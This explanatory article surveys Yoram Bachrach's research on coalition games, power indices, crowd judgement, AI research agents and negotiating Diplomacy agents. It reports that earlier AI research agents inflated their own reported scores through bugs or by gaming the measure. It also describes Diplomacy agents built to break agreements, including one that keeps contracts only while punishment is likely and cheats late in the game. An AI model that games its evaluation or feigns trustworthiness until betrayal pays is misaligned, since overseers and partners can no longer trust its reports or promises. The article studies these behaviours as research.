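# Yoram Bachrach on cooperative AI, game theory and negotiating agents

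## Bachrach's career and the ideas his work rests on

Yoram Bachrach is a computer scientist who studies how self-interested agents, whether people, political parties or computer programs, form groups, divide what the groups earn and keep their agreements. He is a research scientist in London at FAIR, an AI research laboratory at Meta. He previously worked at Microsoft Research (2009–2017) and Google DeepMind (2018–2024). His main subjects have been the mathematics of coalitions, AI agents that negotiate and play the board game Diplomacy, and Cooperative AI, a research programme that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

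The Hebrew University of Jerusalem awarded him a doctorate in 2008 for a thesis titled *Computational aspects of power and stability in cooperative domains*. Power here means how much a group's success depends on a given member. A group is stable if no part of it would do better by leaving. Economists had formulas for both ideas decades earlier, but the formulas cover every group that could form, and thirty agents can form more than a billion. The thesis belongs to the branch of computer science that studies which of these quantities a computer can find quickly, which it can only approximate, and which it can't feasibly compute at all.

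He went from Jerusalem to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. In 2017 he published work on neural networks for question answering with colleagues at DigitalGenius, a customer-service software company, and in 2018 he joined DeepMind. Papers from March and August 2026 list him at FAIR, though *Yoram Bachrach*, his entry in the large online computer science bibliography dblp, still gave DeepMind as his employer that March. The entry lists 106 conference papers and 22 journal articles. He is the sole author of only three, so nearly all the results below are joint work.

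### Games, equilibria and learning

Game theory is the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of strategies. Suppose two traders, A and B, have each promised to ship goods to the other, and no court will enforce the promises. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

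| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks the promise** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one unit more by breaking its promise (4 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't). B faces the same payoffs. If each follows its own interest, both break their promises and get 1. Their strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both are still worse off than if they had kept their promises, which would have given them 3 each.

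The traders have mixed motives, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The payoffs in the four cells add up to 6, 4, 4 and 2, so the traders' choices affect the total as well as how it is split. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total. Two players in a zero-sum game such as chess have nothing to offer each other, because whatever one gains the other loses. With a third player, two can ally at the expense of the other. Diplomacy, in which seven players compete to divide one board, is therefore a useful test for agents that are supposed to cooperate, even though it is zero-sum.

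Non-cooperative game theory studies games like the one in the table above, where each player picks its own strategy and nothing binds it to a promise. Cooperative game theory assumes that groups can make binding deals, and it leaves out the individual moves. It assigns a value to every group and studies which groups will form and how their members will share the proceeds. If a court enforced the traders' contract and the payoffs were money, A and B could each be sure of 1 alone, and the pair could be sure of 6. They would still have to settle how to split the 6. Bachrach's thesis is on cooperative game theory, but much of his DeepMind work is on non-cooperative games, where an agreement lasts only as long as the agents have a reason to keep it.

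That later work also relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number as its reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. If two such agents take the traders' places and each is trained on its own payoff, they will usually learn to break their promises, because breaking them brings a higher payoff at every stage of training. They then do badly together, even though each has learned its task well.

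### Crowds, recommendations and rankings

Much of Bachrach's work is not about negotiation, though some of it uses the same tools. At Microsoft, he worked on combining many people's answers. An old argument for doing this is that if three people each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since people tend to make the same mistakes.

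In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) tested the idea on real answers. They took the responses of British teenagers aged 15 to 17 to a standard intelligence test of 60 visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers, combined them into a single answer sheet, and scored it as if one person had filled it in. They combined the responses in two ways. The first took the most common answer to each puzzle. The second used a statistical model in which each participant knows the answer with some unknown probability and otherwise guesses at random. The model estimates these probabilities and the correct answers together, so a person who seems reliable on other puzzles counts for more on this one. The crowd's score rose quickly with its size, then levelled off. Small, homogeneous crowds scored well above their cleverest member.

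The team then used cooperative game theory to measure how much each person had contributed to the crowd's score. They treated the participants as players and the pooled IQ of any group as that group's value. Each person's share was the Shapley value, which is the amount a member adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join. The shares add up to the score of the whole crowd. A person who solves puzzles nobody else can solve can add a lot, while someone who repeats what the others already know may add little even with a good score. The participants had no reason to lie and did not confer, and Bachrach and colleagues set aside the case of people who want to sway the result, which is the subject of most of his other work.

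In the same year, Bachrach, Graepel, Minka and Guiver published *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers*, which adds question difficulty to this kind of model. The model infers each person's ability, each question's difficulty and the correct answers from the completed answer sheets alone. It can also choose the next question for a person based on which answer should remove the most uncertainty. This adaptive test needed fewer questions than a fixed one to reach the same accuracy.

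Bachrach, Kosinski and colleagues (2012), in *Personality and patterns of Facebook usage*, compared people's profiles with their results on a questionnaire that measures five personality traits. They predicted the traits from features such as the number of friends, photos and group memberships. The predictions were best for extraversion and neuroticism and worst for agreeableness. These results are averages over many users, and a profile is a much weaker guide to any one user's personality.

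The Xbox work used geometry to solve a narrower problem, finding the best film for a user quickly. A recommender system often represents each user and each film as a vector, or list of numbers, and predicts how much user u will like film x from the inner product u·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Scoring every film for every user takes too long. Fast methods exist for finding the film vector nearest to the user's, but the nearest film is not always the best one. The squared distance between u and x is |u|² + |x|² − 2u·x, so a film with a long vector can be far from a user who would like it.

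Bachrach, Finkelstein and colleagues solved this problem in *Speeding up the Xbox recommender system* (2014) by adding one coordinate to each vector. If M is the length of the longest film vector, each film vector x gets the extra entry √(M² − |x|²) and each user vector u gets an extra 0. The squared distance between them is then |u|² + M² − 2u·x. For a given user, the first two terms are the same for all films, so the nearest film is the one with the highest inner product, and the fast methods apply. The team combined this exact step with an approximate search, which made the recommendations slightly worse but much faster to compute.

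The DigitalGenius project concerned answer selection, in which a program is given a question and a list of candidate answers and must pick the right one. Neural networks for this task use attention, a mechanism that weights each part of a text by how much it seems to matter. Earlier designs set the weights from a local view of the text at the point the network had reached. Bachrach, Zukov Gregoric and colleagues (2017), in *An Attention Mechanism for Answer Selection*, added a global view of the whole answer, based on how often each word occurs in it. The combination did better than designs that used only the local view.

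At DeepMind he returned to pooling judgements, this time to rank AI agents. Averaging an agent's scores across tasks gives misleading rankings when the tasks use different scales. Suppose agent A beats agent B by 51 points to 50 on two tasks, and B beats A by 1,000 to 0 on a third. The average puts B far ahead only because the third task awards more points. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson, Bachrach and colleagues proposed treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, so A wins by two votes to one. Their follow-up, *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, turns such votes into numerical ratings. It guarantees the top rating to an agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head majorities, which the Elo system used in chess does not. But votes ignore margins, so if the third task was the one that mattered, the result would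 not show a buyer that A had failed it completely.

### AI research agents at Meta

Since joining Meta, Bachrach has worked mainly on AI research agents. These are language models run by a program, called a scaffold, that lets them propose a machine-learning experiment, write the code, run it, read the score and try again. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) described this process as a search through possible solutions. One part of the agent selects an earlier attempt to build on, and another determines how to change it. They tested combinations of the two on past contests from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions and awards medals. Their best combination raised the share of attempts that would have won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

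In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do better when their first ideas are more varied. They analysed 11,000 runs, which had used 264,000 GPU hours. For each agent, they recorded which kinds of model it planned to train in its opening attempts and measured the variety by Shannon entropy, which is 0 if every plan is the same, 1 if the plans are split evenly between two kinds and 4 if they are split evenly among sixteen. Agents with more varied plans tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

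That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents fell into two clusters, one built on stronger language models and one on weaker ones, and a stronger model might produce both more varied ideas and better code. So the team also ran an experiment on 22 tasks, keeping the language model fixed and changing the instructions to ask for similar ideas, and performance fell. This is much better support for the claim, though the changed instructions also dropped a cue telling the agent to start simple and move on to more complex solutions, which may explain some of the loss.

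Progress since then has been quick. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent eight processors to work on in parallel. They also hid the scoring data from it, because earlier agents had reported their own results and sometimes inflated them, through bugs or by gaming the measure. After 24 hours on 30 Kaggle contests, the agent's average percentile rank was 81.5, compared with 72.7 for the best earlier system. It also beat the best published human result on six of 20 separate research tasks.

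Such agents are now limited mostly by the resources needed to run experiments, since they can think of far more than they can run. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a language model compare 15 candidate experiments in a knockout tournament and ran only the winner. On a scale where 1 equals the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Running all 15 and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the pilot version achieved about 70% of the possible gain.

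Little of this is game theory, but Bachrach still works on the subject. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes an auction in which AI agents of different sizes bid for tasks by submitting short plans, which are scored for cost and expected value. Small agents on their own fell behind as tasks got harder, and the auction was a way to keep using them where they were good enough. In the abstract of a talk he gave as a Meta researcher, published on the University of Bath's *Invited Speaker* page, Bachrach says that game theory and machine learning together can offer a good foundation for cooperative AI systems.

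## How coalitions share power and reward

Bachrach's thesis studies power and stability in coalition games. A coalition game gives every group S of agents a value v(S), the amount the group can earn by working together. In a weighted voting game, each agent has a weight, and a group wins if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. A group has value 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, parties A and B have 49 each, party C has 2, and a government needs 51. No party can govern alone, but any two can, so C, with only 2 seats, is as useful a partner to A as B is.

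### Measuring power

A power index measures how often an agent's joining turns a losing group into a winning one. The Shapley value, which divided up the score in the crowd IQ study, is one such index. For agent i it is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where n is the number of agents, the sum runs over all n! orders of joining, and P is the group that has joined before i. The parliament has six orders, and in each of them the second party to join completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

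The Banzhaf index counts groups instead of orders. The parties other than A can form four groups: nobody, B, C, or B and C together. A turns B alone or C alone into a winner and makes no difference to the other two groups, so its raw index is 2/4. B and C have the same index. Using these numbers as shares of a reward requires scaling them to add up to 1, which again gives 1/3 each.

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index can give an agent different shares in the same game. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) describes a game with a quota of 5, one agent of weight 2 and four of weight 1. The heavier agent's share is 2/5 by the Shapley value but only 5/17, about 0.29, by the scaled Banzhaf index. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other division meets four conditions at once. It pays out exactly the total, pays interchangeable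 agents the same, pays nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and gives each agent the sum of its shares when two games are added together. These conditions concern only contribution, so someone who thinks that need or effort should count has no reason to accept the result as fair.

### Estimating power by sampling

Going through every order soon becomes impossible as the number of players grows. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) report in *Approximating power indices* that computing exact Shapley values this way took about an hour on an ordinary PC for a game with 13 players. In weighted voting games, faster methods work if the weights are small whole numbers, because a program can then count groups by their total weight without listing them. In general, though, computing the Shapley value for these games is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to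 any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

Bachrach and colleagues estimate the indices by random sampling. To estimate agent A's Banzhaf index, their program flips a coin for each of the other agents to decide whether it is in the group, then checks whether adding A turns the group from losing to winning. The estimate is the fraction of samples in which it does. For the Shapley value, the program draws a random order in which the agents join and checks whether the group goes from losing to winning when A joins.

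The error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. With k samples, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). To keep that probability below δ, it is enough to take

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence calls for 18,445 samples, whether the game has ten agents or ten thousand. In the team's tests on games with 12 agents, about a quarter of the prescribed samples was usually enough.

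But the error is absolute. If a thousand agents share the power, their average Shapley value is 0.001, so an error of 0.01 is ten times the average. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. The team also proved that, for the Banzhaf index, no method that can only query the values of groups can do much better. A method that makes no random choices needs exponentially many queries even for modest accuracy.

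### Stability and what it costs

A fair division can still be unstable. If A, B and C govern together and split a reward of 1 equally, but any two of them could govern alone and collect the full reward, A and B could drop C and take 1/2 each. C could then offer A 0.6 to change sides, leaving 0.4 for C, and B could outbid C. The core is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more by leaving. Here, a division in the core would have to give each pair of parties at least 1. Adding these three conditions counts every party twice, so the total would have to be at least 3/2, or 1.5. The core is empty because there is only 1 to share.

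In games where every group either wins or loses, the core is empty unless some agent has a veto, meaning that no group can win without it. If there are such agents, every division in the core gives them the whole reward.

In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009), Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues asked how large a subsidy an outsider would have to add to keep everyone together. The outsider pays the full group only if nobody leaves, and the members divide the subsidy as they like. The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy that allows a division in which no group gains by leaving. Formally, it is the smallest total payment that gives every group S at least v(S), minus the value of the full group. In the parliament, paying each party 0.5 satisfies every pair, so the total is 1.5 and the cost of stability is 0.5.

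For n agents of equal weight w and a quota q, the cost is n/⌈q/w⌉ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The parliament works like three agents of weight 1 with a quota of 2, so the formula again gives 3/2 − 1 = 0.5.

An outside subsidy can also keep a group together when its members share a cost. *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of three hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A machine that can serve two hospitals costs $5 million, and one that can serve all three costs $9 million. However the three divide the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million and could save money by buying the smaller machine. If the city contributes $1.5 million, each hospital can pay $2.5 million, and no pair has a reason to leave.

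The table gives upper limits on the total payment, including the subsidy, as a multiple of what the full group earns. In all the games it covers, adding members never lowers a group's value. A game is superadditive if two separate groups never lose by merging, and anonymous if a group's value depends only on its size.

| Kind of game | Limit for n agents | Limit for 9 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any | n | 9 |
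| Superadditive | √n | 3 |
| Superadditive weighted voting | 2 | 2 |
| Superadditive and anonymous | 2n/(n + 1) | 1.8 |

The limit of n applies when every agent can win alone, because each must then receive the full prize to stay. The √n limit is more surprising, since in a superadditive game the agents as a whole always do best by working together. In one example, seven agents form seven winning trios, with each agent in three trios and any two trios sharing exactly one agent. Each trio must receive at least 1. The sum of the seven trios' payments counts every agent three times, so the total paid to the agents must be at least 7/3, and the outsider has to put in more than the agents earn themselves. The parliament's 1.5 is the most that any superadditive game with three agents can require.

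In a weighted voting game with large weights, it is computationally hard even to decide whether a given subsidy is enough. Bachrach and colleagues found a fast method that approximates the smallest sufficient subsidy as closely as desired. They also showed that paying each agent its weight divided by the quota, up to a maximum of 1, is always enough and never totals more than twice the minimum. In the parliament, this rule pays out a total of 100/51, or about 1.96, compared with the minimum of 1.5.

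### False names and changed quotas

If rewards depend on power, agents have a reason to manipulate their power. One agent can pose as two on the internet, and a political party can split before an election. Suppose two players have weight 2 each and the quota is 4. Each needs the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them splits into two players of weight 1, a winning group needs all three players. Each now gets 1/3, so the player that split gets 2/3 in total.

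With a quota of 3, the same split hurts the player who makes it. Before the split, the two players still need each other and get 1/2 each. Afterwards, the player of weight 2 can win with either of the small players, but they can't win without it. It completes the winning group in four of the six orders, so the splitter gets only 1/3.

Aziz and colleagues proved that these are the extreme cases for two players. In a game with n players, splitting in two multiplies a player's Shapley value by at most 2n/(n + 1) and divides it by at most (n + 1)/2. For n = 2, the limits are 4/3 and 3/2, which take 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3. So a split can never double a player's share, but in a large game it can remove most of it. Whether a split helps can also depend on the index. In the game with a quota of 5, if the agent of weight 2 splits in half, all six players are alike and its two halves together hold 1/3.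 Its share falls from 2/5 to 1/3 by the Shapley value but rises from 5/17 to 1/3 by the scaled Banzhaf index.

Deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no fast method is known that works for every game. Aziz and colleagues treat this as a barrier to cheating, but it is a weak one, because a cheat needs only one good split in one game. Their paper also gives fast methods for small weights and randomised methods for the rest.

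Whoever sets the quota can shift power without changing anyone's weight. If the parliament's quota rises from 51 to 52, C can no longer complete a majority, and its power falls from a third to nothing. A better use of the quota is to bring power into line with weight. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* summarises earlier work, some of it by Bachrach, which found that a quota of about half the total weight does this with high probability. That result depends on assumptions about how the weights arise, and such a quota can fail badly in particular cases, as it does in the parliament, where the quota is just over half.

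### Skills, networks and failures

In a coalitional skill game, a model that Bachrach and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2008, each agent has a set of skills and each task requires certain skills. A group's value depends on which tasks its members' combined skills cover. Suppose a task worth 1 needs a programmer and a designer, and the agents are two programmers and one designer. The task can't be done without the designer, so the only stable division, the core, gives the designer everything. If one programmer received anything, the designer and the other programmer could leave and split that amount between them. The Shapley value, which is meant to be fair, gives the designer 2/3 and each programmer 1/6, so someone has to choose between the stable division and the fair one.

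In *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, the DeepMind researcher Kalesha Bullard (2025) proposed using skill games to think about groups of AI agents, which may together do things that none of them can do alone. Agents working separately leave many of their skills unused, but one large team isn't always best, so the problem is to find the best division into teams. Bullard suggested adding a safety cost so that a designer could weigh the tasks a team completes against the risk it creates. The talk contained no experiment, and the hard part would be quantifying that cost.

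Connectivity games apply the same theory to communication networks. In the version Bachrach, Ely Porat and Rosenschein studied, each agent owns one node of a network, and a group wins if its nodes connect certain important servers. If two servers can communicate only through relay A and then through either B or C, the relays are in the same position as the designer and the two programmers. A has a Shapley value of 2/3, which also indicates that its failure would do the most damage. The power indices are hard to compute in general networks but easy in trees, which have only one route between any two nodes. The core is easy to compute in any network, because one can find the agents with a veto by removing each node in turn and checking whether the servers are still connected.

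*Solving Cooperative Reliability Games*, by Bachrach, Reshef Meir, Michal Feldman and Moshe Tennenholtz, covers games in which agents can fail. Each agent drops out with some probability, and a group's value is the probability that its remaining members can win. They found that unreliability can make an unstable game stable. Suppose each party in the parliament takes part with probability p, independently of the others. A pair now has value p², because both must take part. All three together have value 3p² − 2p³, the probability that at least two do. An equal split keeps every pair from leaving as long as p is at most 3/4. At p = 1/2, a pair could earn 1/4 by leaving, but its two members already receive 1/3 between them. The pair now benefits from keeping the third party, which can fill in if one of them drops out. Unreliability also lowers the total expected reward, which falls from 1 to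 1/2 at p = 1/2.

### What learning agents do

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) tested whether negotiators would actually arrive at the Shapley value, using agents that knew nothing of the theory and learned only from their own rewards. The agents played weighted voting games with five players, a quota of 15 and weights that averaged about 6, so a winning team typically needed three members. Agents left out of the team got nothing.

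The team built two environments. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a split of the reward. If everyone in the proposed team accepts, the deal is made. If anyone refuses, either another round begins or the game ends and no agent gets a reward. In Team Patches, the agents move around a 15-by-15 grid with coloured patches, and each sets the share it demands. A deal is made when the agents on one patch have enough combined weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward. Both environments enforce deals automatically, so agents can't break them.

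The researchers first tested the learners against hand-built bots in Propose-Accept. They trained some groups of five learners and others in which a bot replaced one learner, then compared what the learner and the bot earned from the same seat. The learners averaged 0.203 of the reward, compared with 0.178 for a bot that divided rewards in proportion to weight and 0.185 for one that used Shapley values. An even average over five seats can't exceed 0.2, so the learners' figure is slightly too high, but the gaps are much larger than that error. The bots were not strong opponents, since they chose their teams at random and accepted an offer that exactly matched the share they calculated as fair only half the time. The learners had also trained alongside the bot they faced. When they had trained with the weight-based bot instead, the Shapley bot earned slightly more, 0.188, but still less than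 the learners.

The researchers then compared the learners' average earnings with their Shapley values on 20 sets of weights. In both environments, the two were usually close. The exceptions were games with very unequal power, where strong agents earned more than weak ones but by less than the Shapley value implies. These games are rare but the most informative, because when power is nearly equal, agents that simply shared evenly on average would fit the theory just as well.

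A small neural network trained directly on 2,400 solved games predicted Shapley values, which measure each player's power, well in new games. Giving the negotiating agents the correct values as an extra input made little difference to their results. The agents therefore didn't fall short because they couldn't work out who was powerful. The cause is more likely to be the rules of the negotiation, or the difficulty of learning while the other agents are learning too.

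The rules affect how agents split the reward. In the last round of a Propose-Accept game with a fixed number of rounds, a rational agent accepts any offer above zero, so the proposer picks the winning team that requires the smallest total offer and keeps nearly everything. In a one-round version of the parliament with 7 units to share, the proposer would keep 6 and give 1 to a single partner. Over many games with random proposers, each party would still average a third of the reward. Average rewards can therefore match the Shapley value even when individual deals are very unequal.

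An agent's share also depended on its position. In Team Patches, the heaviest agent's share fell sharply when it started far from the patches, because the others had time to reach a deal without it. A coalition game doesn't represent distance or time, so its power indices would not have reflected this effect.

### When nobody knows what a group is worth

All these methods require a way to find the value of any group. In a parliament, this only means adding up seats. In the crowd IQ study, it was practical because rescoring a smaller crowd takes almost no effort. For a team of engineers or AI agents, it could mean repeating the project with one set of members after another.

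Later work has tried to reduce the calculation needed. In *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022), Daphne Cornelisse, Bachrach and colleagues trained neural networks on solved games to predict fair or stable divisions directly. The networks also worked on games with more players than the training games had. They can produce an answer quickly once the game has been described, but the predicted division is not guaranteed to be acceptable to every group.

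In 2024, Ian Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues published *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, which presents algorithms for approximating the least core. This is the set of divisions that minimize the most any group could gain by leaving. In the parliament, it is the equal split, under which each pair receives 2/3 and could gain 1/3 by leaving. The algorithms sample groups and adjust the payments step by step instead of listing every group. They still need the value of each group they sample, and if a team has only ever worked as a whole, the only observed value is the full team's.

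## How learning agents form alliances and keep agreements

In the team-formation experiments, the software enforced every deal. Without enforcement, two agents may fail to form an alliance that would benefit them both. Hughes, Leibo, Bachrach and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In an alliance dilemma, two players in a larger contest would both gain by cooperating, but greed or fear gives each a reason not to.

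### Allies in a zero-sum game

One of their examples, Matching, works with three coins. Each player picks heads or tails. A player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing, and the others get 1/2 each. If all three match, each gets 1/3. Suppose player C always picks heads. A and B then face this game, with A's payoff first:

| | B picks tails | B picks heads |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks tails** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
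| **A picks heads** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If A and B both pick tails, they get 1/2 each and leave C with nothing, but a player who picks tails alone gets nothing. Heads gives A at least as much as tails whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes both towards heads, which gives them 1/3 each. In the team's simulations, this happened from every starting point except the alliance, where both already picked tails.

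To see how common such dilemmas are, the researchers generated 1,000 symmetric games with three players and two actions each. In 54% of them, a third player with a fixed strategy could put the other two in an alliance dilemma.

Gifting is a longer game in which three players start with five chips each. On every turn, a player either gives one of its own chips to someone else or throws it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied players split it. If everyone throws chips away, each gets 1/3. Two players who exchanged chips would get 1/2 each, but the one that gives first may get nothing back. Three learning agents soon stopped giving, but when the researchers replaced one of them with a bot that copied another agent's behaviour, the agent it copied learned to give.

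The researchers then added contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, the move it wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two agents named the same contract, the software forced both to carry it out. Two agents that could make contracts consistently shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could make them, they competed for partners.

In a version closer to contract law, a signer had six turns to keep its promise or lose 1 unit of reward. This was harder to learn, because agents that move at random early in training break most of their contracts and learn never to sign. The researchers addressed this by making the agents offer some contracts during training. The agents first agreed to throw chips away and only later to exchange them. They gave less than under forced contracts, probably because some still broke their promises.

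Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips to a growing economy, though they warn that the model is a toy. The comparison is too generous because the prize is always 1, so the third player loses whatever the two allies gain.

### Learning Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy has the same problem on a much larger scale. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding more than half of them. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Players write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't exchange messages, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

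In 2020, the best program for this version was DipNet, a neural network that imitated moves from about 150,000 human games. It was still far weaker than good human players, and attempts to improve it by reinforcement learning had failed. One difficulty is that a player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of moves per turn, far too many to compare. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), again with Bachrach, got past this in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Their method works as follows:

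1. Train one network on human games to propose moves, and another to estimate each player's chance of winning from a position.
2. In each position, draw a limited number of candidate moves for one player from the first network, and several samples of what the other six might do.
3. Play each candidate one turn ahead against all the samples, average the second network's estimates of the result, and choose the candidate with the highest average.
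4. Play many games this way, train the networks to predict the chosen moves and the winners, and return to step 2.

The simplest version looks for the best reply to the latest agent. This can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the team also built versions that draw on earlier agents.

Each test put one agent against six copies of a different agent. An agent no better than its opponents should score about 14%, or one in seven. The three main versions of the new agent scored between 19.4% and 26.4% against six copies of DipNet, while a single DipNet scored at most 2.3% against six copies of a new agent. Anthony and colleagues call the version that replies to a mixture of all earlier agents their strongest. It did best against the other new agents, but its 19.4% against DipNet was the lowest of the three. All the agents had weaknesses that a specialised opponent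 could exploit, and the most effective of these opponents won 48% of its games against six copies of its target.

To check that training had improved the agent, the team analysed a contest in which each of seven players picks a saved version of the agent to play on its behalf. In equilibrium, the players mostly picked recent versions, which suggests steady improvement. Such equilibria are hard to compute because the payoff table grows quickly. With seven players and 21 options each, it covers 1.8 billion outcomes.

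*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021), by Ian Gemp and colleagues, presents a method that uses only a sample of the table. It estimates how much each player could gain by changing its own strategy, then adjusts all the strategies in small steps to reduce the average gain, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The method isn't guaranteed to reach one, but it came close in experiments on games of this size, which were far too large for earlier methods.

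### Negotiating a deal

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, by Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), with Bachrach as the last author, is the most detailed study of agreements in this line of work. They took the no-press agents, stopped their training and added a way to negotiate before each turn. Two players could agree to a contract restricting the moves each could make on the next turn, which the software enforced at first.

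Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace. Neither side may enter a province the other occupies, take or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it estimates that this gives it a higher chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both propose it.

The Propose-Choose protocol allows contracts that specify every move both sides will make. Each agent offers one contract to each of the others, then picks one from all those it has offered or received. A deal requires both sides to pick the same contract, so an agent that asks for too much is likely to get no deal.

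The agents choose among contracts using the Nash bargaining score, which multiplies the two sides' gains over what each could expect without the deal. In this invented example, A's fallback, its chance of winning without a deal, is 10%. The last two columns show the score, in squared percentage points, for two values of B's fallback.

| Deal | A's chance | B's chance | Score if B's fallback is 20% | Score if B's fallback is 23% |
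|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18% | 21% | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0 |
| Y | 14% | 24% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Z | 12% | 26% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

With a fallback of 20%, Y wins although X has the larger total gain, because the product favours balanced deals. If B could reach 23% through a deal with someone else, X would leave B worse off and Z would win. A good alternative therefore gets B better terms. The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the other players' negotiations too, and consider only a sample of the possible contracts.

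Agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as those that did not under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate.

### Breaking a deal

Agreements aren't binding under the rules of Diplomacy, so the researchers then removed the enforcement. They built a Simple Deviator, which agrees to contracts and then moves as if it hadn't, and a Conditional Deviator, which assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for its own best move. Both beat the agents that always kept their word, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often.

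Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. In one, agents called Binary Negotiators stop communicating for the rest of the game with any agent that has broken a contract with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but did not always eliminate it when few players used the defence.

Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the offender lose. They choose the move with the highest value of Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where Vᵢ is their own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α is the weight on punishment, set to 1 in the experiments. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 15%, and another gives them 18% and 8%. An ordinary agent takes the first move, but a Sanctioning Agent takes the second because the difference is 10 points rather than 5. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning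 Agents did.

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, which provokes punishment early. The team therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned the thresholds for these two conditions to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games for each setting.

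The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the Sanctioning Agents, respectively. When it cheated, it did so late in the game, as human players often do. Under Mutual Proposal, it cheated on average at turn 82 in games that lasted about 101 turns.

### How much honesty the sanctions bought

Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctioning promotes mostly truthful communication. The percentages support this if every contract counts equally, but the Learned Deviator broke contracts when it mattered most, and it won more than half of the games in which it broke one. It is better described as an agent that keeps agreements while punishment is likely than as an honest one.

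Breaches were also unusually easy to detect. A contract listed permitted moves, and every move became public at the end of the turn, so a program could check for a breach without judgement. Two sides can disagree about whether a promise such as "I'll help you in the south" was kept, and in many real negotiations one side can't see what the other has done. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple protocols instead of natural language, and they leave hidden information as an open problem.

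If many agents cheat, punishing them weakens an agent's own position, so each would do better to leave the punishing to others. The researchers tested this and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, so further learning could lead agents to stop punishing or start cheating. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a blog post about the study, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) accept that this could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that agents may also need to meet repeatedly or keep their reputations from game to game.

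### Negotiating in plain language

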